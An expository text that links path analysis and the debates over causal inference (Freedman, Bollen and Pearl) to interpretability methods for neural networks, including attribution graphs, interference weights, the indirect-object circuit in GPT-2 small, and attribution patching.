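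The statistician David Freedman described the general problem as a difference between selecting and setting. His *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997) gives a hypothetical table of cervical cancer rates, with 100 cases per 100,000 women overall and 80 per 100,000 among women exposed to neither herpes nor chlamydia. The lower rate comes from selecting the unexposed women. Eliminating both infections would be setting, and it would lower the overall rate to 80 if the infections caused the extra cases. Epidemiologists, however, favoured the view that certain strains of human papilloma virus cause the cancer, and that herpes and chlamydia are only signs that a woman has probably been exposed to that virus. If so, eliminating the two infections would leave the rate at about 100.

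The usual remedy is to add variables to the diagram, but it is hard to know when to stop. Freedman (1987), in *As Others See Us*, imagines a regression in which each extra year of education goes with 5% more income. Family background influences both education and income, so the investigator adds it, but age, sex and ability may matter too.

Freedman found an example of how much this can change a result in the sociologist Keith Hope's study of the schooling and careers of Scottish boys. Hope estimated the direct effect of education on occupation as 0.47 in a model with four variables, and as 0.23 in one that also included personality and qualifications. Boys gain qualifications through schooling, so adding qualifications to the model can move part of education's effect onto an indirect path. Some of the drop may therefore come from this shift rather than from correcting a bias.

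### Different diagrams, same correlations

A researcher can measure every relevant variable and still be unable to tell which way the arrows in a path diagram should point. For example, three diagrams could connect the variables X, M and Y. In the chain, X causes M with a coefficient of 0.6, and M causes Y with a coefficient of 0.5. The reversed chain has the same coefficients but the opposite arrows. In the fork, M causes both X and Y.

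All three imply a correlation of 0.6 between X and M, 0.5 between M and Y, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between X and Y. But they make different predictions about what happens when someone raises M by one unit by hand:

| Diagram | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → M → Y | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed chain: X ← M ← Y | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fork: X ← M → Y | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Diagrams that fit the same observations equally well are called equivalent models. More observations of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but one experiment on M can distinguish all three.

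Correlations can still rule out some diagrams. If X and Y caused M independently, they would not correlate with each other, so an observed correlation of 0.3 between them excludes that diagram. In all three diagrams in the table, X and Y no longer correlate once M is held constant, so a remaining correlation would rule out all three.

Stelzl (1986) worked out rules for changing the arrows in a path diagram to produce equivalent models, which fit the data equally well. MacCallum and colleagues (1993) examined published applications and found that they routinely had equivalent models, often many, and that researchers generally ignored them.

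More diagrams can fit the same data when they may include unmeasured variables. Freedman takes an example from Pearl in which X and Z appear to cause Y. In a rival diagram, two unmeasured variables cause all three, and changing X or Z does not affect Y. The two diagrams can produce exactly the same distribution of observations.

The direction of an arrow can be uncertain even in a carefully controlled regression. In 1899 the statistician Udny Yule studied poor relief in England, where paupers received support either inside a poorhouse or outside it. He found that the number of paupers rose with the ratio of outside to inside support, after adjusting for changes in population and age. He theorized that outside support created paupers. Freedman points out that a district with a rapid influx of paupers might have been unable to build poorhouses fast enough, in which case the paupers caused the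 outside support. In a footnote, Yule told readers to replace "due to" with "associated with".

### When correlations fix the coefficients

A coefficient is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions in the diagram together allow only one value for it. If X affects Y with an unknown coefficient p, and an unseen common cause adds an unknown amount q to their correlation, then from a correlation of 0.6 we can infer only that p + q = 0.6. Here p is not identifiable, because it could be 0.6, 0.3, 0 or negative.

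Bollen and Pearl start with a model of four variables in which each may affect every other, and in which the unmeasured influences on any two of them may be correlated. The model has 12 coefficients and six correlations between unmeasured influences to estimate. The four variables have only six correlations between them, and these data determine none of the coefficients.

They then remove arrows until only a chain is left and assume that the unmeasured influences are independent. The model now has three coefficients, each equal to the correlation between two neighbouring variables. The other three correlations can be used to test the model. For example, if the coefficients are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the two ends of the chain must have a correlation of 0.12, the product of the three.

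The missing arrows make this possible. Bollen and Pearl call a missing arrow a strong assumption, because it requires the effect to be exactly zero, and a drawn arrow a weak one, because it allows the effect to have almost any size. They complain that researchers have often defended the arrows they drew instead of the ones they left out.

Leaving out a common cause doesn't always make an effect unidentifiable. Suppose X affects Y only through M, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, and an unseen cause of both X and Y adds 0.2 to their correlation. The correlations are then 0.6 between X and M, 0.5 between X and Y, and 0.62 between M and Y. Someone who treated the correlation between X and Y as the effect of X would get 0.5. But the coefficient from M to Y, with X held constant, is

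(0.62 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5

Multiplying this by 0.6 gives the true effect of X on Y, 0.3. The calculation works only if no unseen cause connects M with X or Y. Bollen and Pearl give a version of this result that doesn't require linear equations. *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, by Chen and Pearl, surveys other rules for determining identifiability from a diagram.

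Coefficients can be identifiable and still be wrong. Once the researcher has chosen the chain, the reversed chain or the fork, the correlations determine every coefficient, but they do not distinguish between the three diagrams.

### Freedman's criticism and the reply

Path analysis spread through sociology in the 1960s. In 1967 Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan published a path model that connected American men's occupations with their education and their fathers' social position. Freedman calls it one of the most influential applications of statistical modelling to social data, and thinks it set the pattern for much later research. He chose a more recent book for detailed criticism, Hope's comparison of Scotland with the United States.

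Freedman's main objection was that path analysis assumes a causal theory rather than producing one. It estimates the coefficients of a diagram the researcher has already drawn, without testing any major part of the theory behind the diagram. A coefficient predicts the result of an intervention only if the data arose as if from an experiment that set the values of the causes, applied a linear formula to them, and added noise unrelated to them.

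Hope gave little reason to believe this. In his model, education depended on IQ and father's occupation, and the son's occupation depended on all three. He left out character because he lacked comparable data. He measured education as years completed in the United States but as the type of course taken in Scotland. Yet he concluded from fairly small differences between the coefficients that Scotland was more meritocratic.

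Such comparisons have another weakness, because a path coefficient depends on how much the cause varies. Suppose Y = X + U in two countries, where U is noise with a variance of 1. If the variance of X is 1 in the first country and 4 in the second, the path coefficients are about 0.71 and 0.89. Yet the same law holds in both countries, where one more unit of X raises Y by one unit. Freedman warns that researchers who standardise their variables may overlook such a law. But researchers who don't standardise will miss a law that holds in standard units.

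Freedman also asked what a direct effect could mean in these models, and what the imaginary experiment for measuring it was supposed to hold constant. If Z affects Y both directly and through X, finding the direct effect means raising Z while keeping X fixed. But raising Z also raises X, so something else must push X back down, and the model contains nothing that does this.

He contrasted path models with one of the first uses of least squares, the method path analysts use to fit their equations. In the early nineteenth century, Carl Friedrich Gauss used it to find the asteroid Ceres, which astronomers had lost near the Sun. Gauss knew from Newtonian mechanics which variables mattered and what form the equations took, and astronomers could check his prediction by looking for the asteroid.

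Bollen and Pearl reply that Freedman criticised path analysis for failing to derive a causal theory from non-experimental data alone, which it never attempted and no method can do. Path analysis and its successors, structural equation models, start from causal assumptions and data. They estimate the effects and measure how well the data agree with any testable predictions the assumptions make. A poor fit counts against the assumptions, while a good fit makes them more plausible without proving them.

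They also reject the claim that these models leave the theory untested. Some combinations of assumptions have no testable consequences, but researchers can recognise these and test the rest.

This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify Hope's model. His diagram connected all six pairs of his four variables, so it had six parameters for six correlations and would have fitted any values they took. Bollen and Pearl accept that the data can't test the assumptions of such a model. They still consider its estimates useful for policy if the assumptions are true, but Freedman had asked why anyone should believe that they were.

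The two sides agree more about what evidence would settle the dispute. When rival models fit the data equally well, Bollen and Pearl suggest comparing them under experimental conditions. Freedman wrote that the balance of the argument might be very different if researchers often checked causal models against the results of interventions. Such checks are rare in sociology, because researchers can't send the same boy to two different schools and compare his careers.

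### Effects along a single path

In a linear path diagram, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. If X affects W, and W affects Y both directly and through Z, the effect along X → W → Z → Y is the product of its three coefficients. In a nonlinear system, even a perfect experiment may not reveal the effect along such a path.

Suppose X is a treatment and W is the level of a hormone, which is either high or low. Z is an enzyme whose level always matches the hormone's in ordinary circumstances. Y is a symptom that appears only when the two levels differ, so ordinarily nobody has it.

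Consider two theories of the treatment. Under the first, it does nothing to the hormone. Under the second, it reverses each patient's hormone level, from high to low or from low to high. If half the patients would have a high level without treatment, half will have a high level with it under either theory, so a randomised trial gives the same result. Setting the hormone and the enzyme by hand doesn't help either, since everything after the hormone works the same way under both theories.

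To isolate the path through the enzyme, we would have to let the enzyme respond to the treated hormone level while the symptom responded directly to the untreated level. The two levels are the same under the first theory and the symptom never appears, whereas under the second they always differ and the symptom always appears. The effect along this path is therefore either zero or as large as possible, and we can't determine which from any trial.

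Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when controlled experiments can identify effects along chosen paths. The difficulty in this example is at W, where the chosen path splits from one the researcher wants to exclude. Calculating the effect requires two values of W for the same patient at the same moment, but a trial gives only one.

A researcher can get both values from a neural network by running it once on each of two inputs and recording W each time. In a third run, Z receives the value of W from the new input and Y receives the value from the original input. This is path patching, a form of activation patching in which the changed value reaches only chosen later nodes. It also answers Freedman's question about direct effects, because the researcher specifies which values stay fixed and the program holds them fixed.

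Under Wright's rule, the effects along separate paths add up to the total effect, but in general they need not. Let z = w and y = w × z, and suppose an input change raises w from 1 to 2. The output y rises from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. If only z receives the new value of w, y is 1 × 2 = 2, so the path through z has an effect of 1. The direct path also has an effect of 1. The remaining 1 appears only when both paths change together.

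The third run also puts the network in a state that it might never reach by itself. Normally w and z are equal, but path patching makes them different. The result is exact for that artificial state, but the researcher still has to decide whether it helps explain the network's ordinary behaviour.

### What carries over to neural networks

A network's architecture determines the direction of its arrows, which always run from earlier layers to later ones, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between a chain and its reversal. The researcher can also set M by hand if its effect is in doubt.

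When arrows come from weights, omitting a variable can make an effect look too small, rather than too large as in the earlier regression. Suppose a network computes y = 0.3x + 0.5u. The arrow from x to y is 0.3 whether or not u appears in the graph, so pruning u does not inflate the arrow as it would in a regression. But if x also feeds into u with a weight of 0.6, ablating x lowers y by 0.6 for every unit of x, 0.3 directly and 0.3 through u. A reader of the pruned graph would expect only 0.3.

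Freezing an attention pattern can hide a path in the same way, even if x and y are both in the graph.

The problem of equivalent models returns when researchers replace part of a network with something fitted to its activations. Suppose the original part outputs 2a, and a second quantity, b, equals a on every input used for fitting. Replacements that output 2b or a + b would both fit perfectly. If a and b are both 1, all three versions output 2. If researchers then set a to 0 and leave b at 1, the original outputs 0, but the replacements output 2 and 1. Making the same change in the original and the replacement, as Ameisen and colleagues do, can expose such a difference. Similarly, several different circuits may pass the same faithfulness test.

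Choosing different units can also produce two graphs of the same computation, and interventions may not show which is better. Suppose y = h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. With neurons as nodes, the contributions are 3 and 1. If the nodes are instead the sum of the neurons, 4, and their difference, 2, the sum contributes 4 and the difference contributes 0. Each graph correctly predicts what happens when its own nodes are set to zero, so that test doesn't favor either one. The rest of the network might provide a reason to prefer one. For instance, if a later ReLU acts on the difference alone, a graph that includes the difference as a node will describe that step more simply.

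## Graphs pooled over many inputs: Summit and a one-layer transformer

Researchers often want a graph of how a network handles a whole category of inputs. They can build one by pooling measurements from many individual inputs, or by reading the connections from the weights, which are the same for every input. Either way, some arrows may represent influences that the network never uses.

### How Summit drew a class of images

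*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) was one of the earliest systems to use the name "attribution graph". It drew one graph for each of the 1,000 image classes that InceptionV1, a widely used image classifier, had learned to recognise. Each node was a channel, which is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. A channel's activations therefore form a map of where the pattern appears.

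To find the channels important to a class, Hohman and colleagues ran every image of the class through the network and recorded the highest activation in each channel's map. For each image, they ranked the channels in each layer by this value and kept the top ones until their values added up to about 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance to the class was the number of images for which it was kept.

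Summit measured influence in a similar way. Each channel computes its map by adding up contributions from the channels in the previous layer. Each contribution is also a map, which Summit summarised by its highest value. For every image and every receiving channel, it recorded the five channels that contributed most. The number on an arrow was the number of images for which its source was among the target's top five contributors.

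The resulting graph had a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand arrows. Summit cut it down with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. This version started from the activation counts and spread importance along the arrows, so a channel's score depended on its connections as well as its own activity. In each layer, Summit added channels in order of score until they held 7.5% of the total, then drew the arrows between the selected channels.

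An arrow marked 800 in such a graph means that the source was a top-five contributor on 800 images. The number doesn't show how large the contributions were, so you can't use it to predict the result of an ablation. Every channel has five top contributors on every image, even if all five contributions are tiny. Because the method takes the highest value, a channel that mainly suppresses another will rarely get an arrow.

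### People in the graph for a fish

The graph for the tench, a fish, contained no fish or water detectors in its early layers, but many detectors of fingers, hands and people. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training photographs of tench showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, had no people detectors. They concluded that the network uses people detectors to represent the tench.

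This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test it by ablating the people detectors and rerunning the network. Photographs of people will activate the detectors whether or not the network uses those detectors to identify the fish. The lionfish comparison has the same weakness, since lionfish photographs contain few people to detect.

Hohman and colleagues caught a simpler version of this problem. Five channels, including one that responded to the image's frame, were strongly active whatever the image showed, so their high counts made them look important to many classes. The researchers removed all five by hand and rebuilt the graphs. But this check can't detect a channel that is active only on tench photographs and plays no part in recognising the tench.

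### What pooling can hide

A hand and a fish in the same photograph will activate two channels together even if neither channel influences the other, just as a cause omitted from a path diagram can make two variables correlate. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, give an example from a language model in which two features that responded to the word "green" were both active when they asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer from green to red. The answer stayed the same when they inhibited the other, although doing so did change the model's answer when they asked for the hexadecimal code for green.

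Adding scores can also erase an arrow whose sign varies, even within a single text. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections of the language model GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. One ranking added the scores from different positions with their signs, so opposite effects cancelled, while the other added their absolute values. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when the researchers used the same ranking on different subsets of the data.

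*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that adding signed scores over positions cancelled 7 to 13% of their total magnitude across five models. The loss is modest overall, but the GPT-2 result shows that cancellation can affect the most important connections. *DifFRACT* reduces this problem by identifying the sources at each position before adding up their contributions. A source whose contributions cancel then still appears in the graph, with a faint arrow.

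The sign of a connection's score can also vary between samples of data. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores across 10 samples. Some of these sign changes may come from noise in the estimates.

Counts like Summit's can't cancel, but a graph built from them can show a route that no input uses. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, and the arrows A → B and B → C both have a count of 500. The same 500 images may have used both arrows, or half the images may have used the first arrow and the other half the second. If the images split this way, the graph shows a route from A to C that no image used. A route that only 50 images use may not appear.

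A network can also produce the same output through different nodes on different inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

### Virtual weights and interference weights

Reading connections from the weights avoids pooling over inputs, but some of those connections may have no function. The virtual weight between two units is the dot product of the vector the source writes to the residual stream and the vector the target uses to read from it.

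Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. Two features can use it without interfering with each other if one writes in the direction (1, 0), the other writes in the direction (0, 1), and each feature's target reads only that feature's direction. A third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of these. If it writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), its virtual weights to the other two features' targets are 0.6 and 0.8, even if it is unrelated to both.

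*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) also considers defining interference as the difference between a network's actual weights and the ideal weights they approximate. The first definition is easier to test, because a researcher can remove one connection and see whether the model gets worse.

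Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between features that were never active together, which was indirect evidence of interference. In their 18-layer model, such pairs made up a significant proportion of the positive weights even beyond the 99.9999th percentile. The connections might still matter on text outside the sample of about 150 million tokens.

### Scoring the connections of a one-layer transformer

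In August 2026, Turner and colleagues measured interference directly in a transformer small enough for compute-heavy tests. It had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The expanded model had about 331 million connections.

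One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the prediction worse.

They gave connections two scores. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output probabilities would shift if the connection were absent, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a connection that leads directly to an output token, the estimate at each point in the text is

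½ × (s × w)² × p × (1 − p)

where s is the source's activation, w is the virtual weight and p is the probability of the output token. A large weight can therefore have little effect if its target is very unlikely. If s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.026, which is roughly 130 times as much.

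Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the connection is ablated. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The small transformer had a loss of 3.38 nats on new text, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all 4,096 tokens.

The same connection can help on some tokens and hurt on others. Suppose it adds 1 to the score of an output token, which then has a probability of 0.3. Ablating the connection raises the loss by 0.79 if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 if another does. The connection helps on average only if the token comes next more than about 21% of the time. Because the effects vary across tokens, Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the average effect of each connection in a random sample of 7,765.

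In this sample, 47.6% of the connections were helpful on average and 12.7% were dead. Most of the rest were only slightly harmful. The total benefit of the helpful connections was almost 13 times as large as the total damage from the harmful ones.

### Weight size and co-activation as predictors

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it was helpful, because helpful and harmful connections appeared across the whole range of sizes. The largest weights were sometimes helpful. A feature for Chinese text, for example, had its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters that it helps to predict. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic script, and these were ineffective and harmful.

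Effectiveness was a better guide, mainly for the highest-ranked connections. Turner and colleagues took a second sample of 1,111 connections, spread across the effectiveness rankings. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. For "IN", ranking by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

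They also removed connections from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage, except in one group of negative weights.

Even so, the remaining graph was far too large to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. They made this estimate by adding up the effects of separate ablations, so it ignores interactions between connections. They think a better choice of units would help more than a better score.

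Filtering connections by co-activation takes less computation. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting the source's activation only when the target was also active. Pairs that are never active together therefore score zero. Many of the remaining connections were easier to interpret, but some extremely small weights ranked near the top because their features were often active together.

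Turner and colleagues found that a product of weight and activity, similar to co-activation, was close to effectiveness, but they had modified the product to count the effect of keeping a feature off. They didn't test co-activation by itself against helpfulness, so their result only partly supports the simpler filter.

Goel and colleagues tested whether co-activation could help predict the result of an intervention. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature would change the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another language model, Opus 4.7, to pick out that feature. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when shown the texts that most activated each feature. Adding a list of each feature's strongest downstream connections, weighted by co-activation, improved the score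 to 0.381, so the connections contained useful information but were a poor substitute for the intervention.

### Connections that keep a feature off

Filtering by co-activation can also discard important connections. If A always prevents B from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the filter gives the connection a score of zero.

One feature in the one-layer transformer is active on newlines in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position reaches the feature by two routes whose effects nearly cancel. Some of its most effective connections are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Attention gives the feature about as much input on those tokens as on newlines, but the negative connections usually keep it from activating on them.

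Turner and colleagues could detect this because they recalculated whether the feature would be active with each connection removed in turn. Suppose a feature needs an input above 1 to become active. It receives 3 from attention and −4 from a whitespace token, so its total input is −1 and it stays off. A score that counts only active targets is 0 for the negative connection, even though removing that connection raises the input to 3 and turns the feature on.

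The same problem arises in graphs of single prompts, which usually show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for known people that suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

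## The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small: interventions and gradient estimates

Researchers also compared prompts with slightly altered versions to find a circuit in GPT-2 small that is now one of the most studied in any language model. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so researchers can run many thousands of interventions on it and compare the results with faster gradient estimates.

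### Completing a sentence with the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the logits the model gave the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's score minus the other name's, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher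 in 99.3% of them. At a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

The interventions needed a second set of sentences that lacked the information for solving the task. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so neither Anna nor Paul is the obvious answer.

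### Path patching from the output backwards

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used path patching on one head at a time:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the contrasting one, and record all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the chosen head's output taken from the contrasting sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs respond.
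3. Record what now reaches the target, which can be the model's final output or the input of a later head.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the target's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every path through them. Paths through MLPs stay open, so a "direct effect" in this experiment is one that passes through no other attention head. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

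Only a few heads near the end of the model had a large direct effect on the output. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) greatly lowered the logit difference. These three heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and seem to copy whatever name they attend to. To test for copying, the researchers took the model's early representation of a name and multiplied it by each head's weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was then among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

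Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, worked against the right answer by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Patching them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. A head calculates a query at its current position and compares it with a key from each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys match best, and copies information called values from them. The researchers patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from John. They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to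 "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph that freezes attention patterns could not show this step. It would show the name movers copying "Mary" but not why they attend to that name.

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", where earlier heads have recorded that the name is a repeat. Some of these earlier heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have recorded that the preceding word was "John". The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Each head is included only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

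### Tests of the circuit

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They kept the MLPs intact in this test. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on the MLPs, which the explanation doesn't cover.

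The score also couldn't establish that all 26 heads belonged, because a simpler circuit with half as many heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. When they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, the 26-head circuit passed this test and the simpler one failed. But even the 26-head circuit left out something the model could use when other heads were removed. When they searched for the most damaging set, one head at a time, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference.

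Later studies often use a simpler test, circuit completeness, which asks how much of the behaviour remains after one ablates the circuit itself. The ideal is 0. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of a set of contributions that adds up to the output.)

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the explanation on sentences they had not used to find it.

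### Heads that take over

Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest direct effects in favour of the right answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads doing the same job. They named eight of them backup name movers, and these eight make up almost a third of the 26-head circuit.

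Before the ablation, four of the eight heads already behaved much like weak name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of them attended equally to both names. After the ablation, the two heads that work against the right answer did so less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, the backup heads add 0.5 and the opposing heads subtract 1, for a total of 2.5. After someone ablates the name movers, the backup heads add 2.3 and the opposing heads add nothing, so the total is 2.3. The ablation lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, which is the name movers' total effect. An arrow of 3 from the name movers to the output is also correct, because it gives their direct effect.

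This redundancy differs from that in the small network, where either of two nodes was enough to keep the output at 1. Both of those nodes were fully active all along, whereas most of the backup heads' contribution appears only after the ablation. The ablation therefore changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might be the cause, but they didn't test this.

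Measuring only direct effects on the output would not solve the problem. As Kramár and colleagues point out, a node at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the final prediction, even if the prediction depends heavily on it. The heads that detect the repeated "John" are an example. Ablating heads in groups can reveal backups, but 26 heads form about 67 million groups, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them.

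### Automating the search

A researcher tracing a circuit by hand must decide at every step which heads to follow. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output through the network's connections. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a contrasting prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the substitution stays in place for the rest of the search. The remaining connections form the circuit.

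Every test requires running the model again. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* counts 32,491 connections, or edges, between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, so testing each one on a single prompt takes 32,491 runs. A larger model has more edges, and each run takes longer.

ACDC's tests are real interventions, but its result can depend on their order. In the small network where either h₁ or h₂ is enough to keep the output at 1, testing h₁ first doesn't change the output, so the algorithm removes h₁. That makes h₂ necessary, so the algorithm keeps it. If it tested h₂ first, it would keep h₁ instead. Either way, the circuit reproduces the output but omits a node that the network was using.

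### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast substitute for activation patching. It uses the same gradient estimate as the small networks, taking the gradient on the original prompt and using the node's activation on a contrasting prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every node in the model.

Kramár and colleagues used these estimates to rank the nodes, then measured the effects of the highest-ranked ones by activation patching. They concentrated on underestimated nodes, because a node ranked too low may never be measured. Overestimating a node does little harm, since patching reveals the error.

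On Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, many of the nodes that the filter missed were queries and keys. Patching them had changed attention a lot, but the gradient did not reflect this because the attention was saturated. The improved method, AtP*, adds the corrections for saturated attention and for cancellation. The first recalculates the attention weights for all the queries and keys, which takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. The second blocks the gradient one layer at a time, which takes up to one backward pass per layer.

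In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important nodes with fewer runs than any of the alternatives, such as patching nodes in random groups. AtP* did better still. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. The correction for cancellation helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because different effects cancelled on different prompts. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case.

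They also devised a check for important nodes that the filter missed. It patches random groups of the remaining nodes and compares the results for groups with and without a given node. If the difference is small, the node probably has little effect. But the calculation assumes that the effects of separate nodes are roughly additive, which is wrong for heads that back each other up.

These tests measure how well the method ranks nodes, and Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence about the sizes of the estimates. Even an estimate that matched activation patching perfectly would understate the name movers' contribution, because activation patching lets the backup heads compensate.

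### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the error in attribution patching's estimates of effect size. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest measured effects, then divided it by the range of all the measured effects. On the indirect-object task, the result was 18.07% in GPT-2 small and 19.78% in Llama-3.1-8B, a model almost 70 times as large.

An error this large can determine whether a head is included in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect by activation patching, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have excluded it. Correcting for curvature raised it to 12th. Wang and colleagues classify 4.11 as a previous-token head, while Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head.

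The correction is more reliable when it divides the change in activation into several steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each step. Five steps reduced the error to 2.97% in GPT-2 small and 3.54% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single-step correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48% because the activations changed too much for one curvature value to describe the whole range. With five steps, the error was 18.03%.

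Correcting every head is often unnecessary. Zhang and Wang corrected only the heads whose curvature term was large relative to the original estimate. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

Attribution patching was less accurate on tasks that required the models to recall facts. Its errors were 42 to 69%, and the five-step correction reduced them only to between 32 and 64%. So good agreement on the indirect-object task is weak evidence that the same estimate will work on other tasks.

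### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces ordinary gradients with frozen ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation divisors and the factors in the smooth activation functions, and halved the gradients through any products inside the MLPs. They used no special rule for attention.

They compared the estimates with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences, swapping the subject and the indirect object within each pair. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and measured effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

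| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
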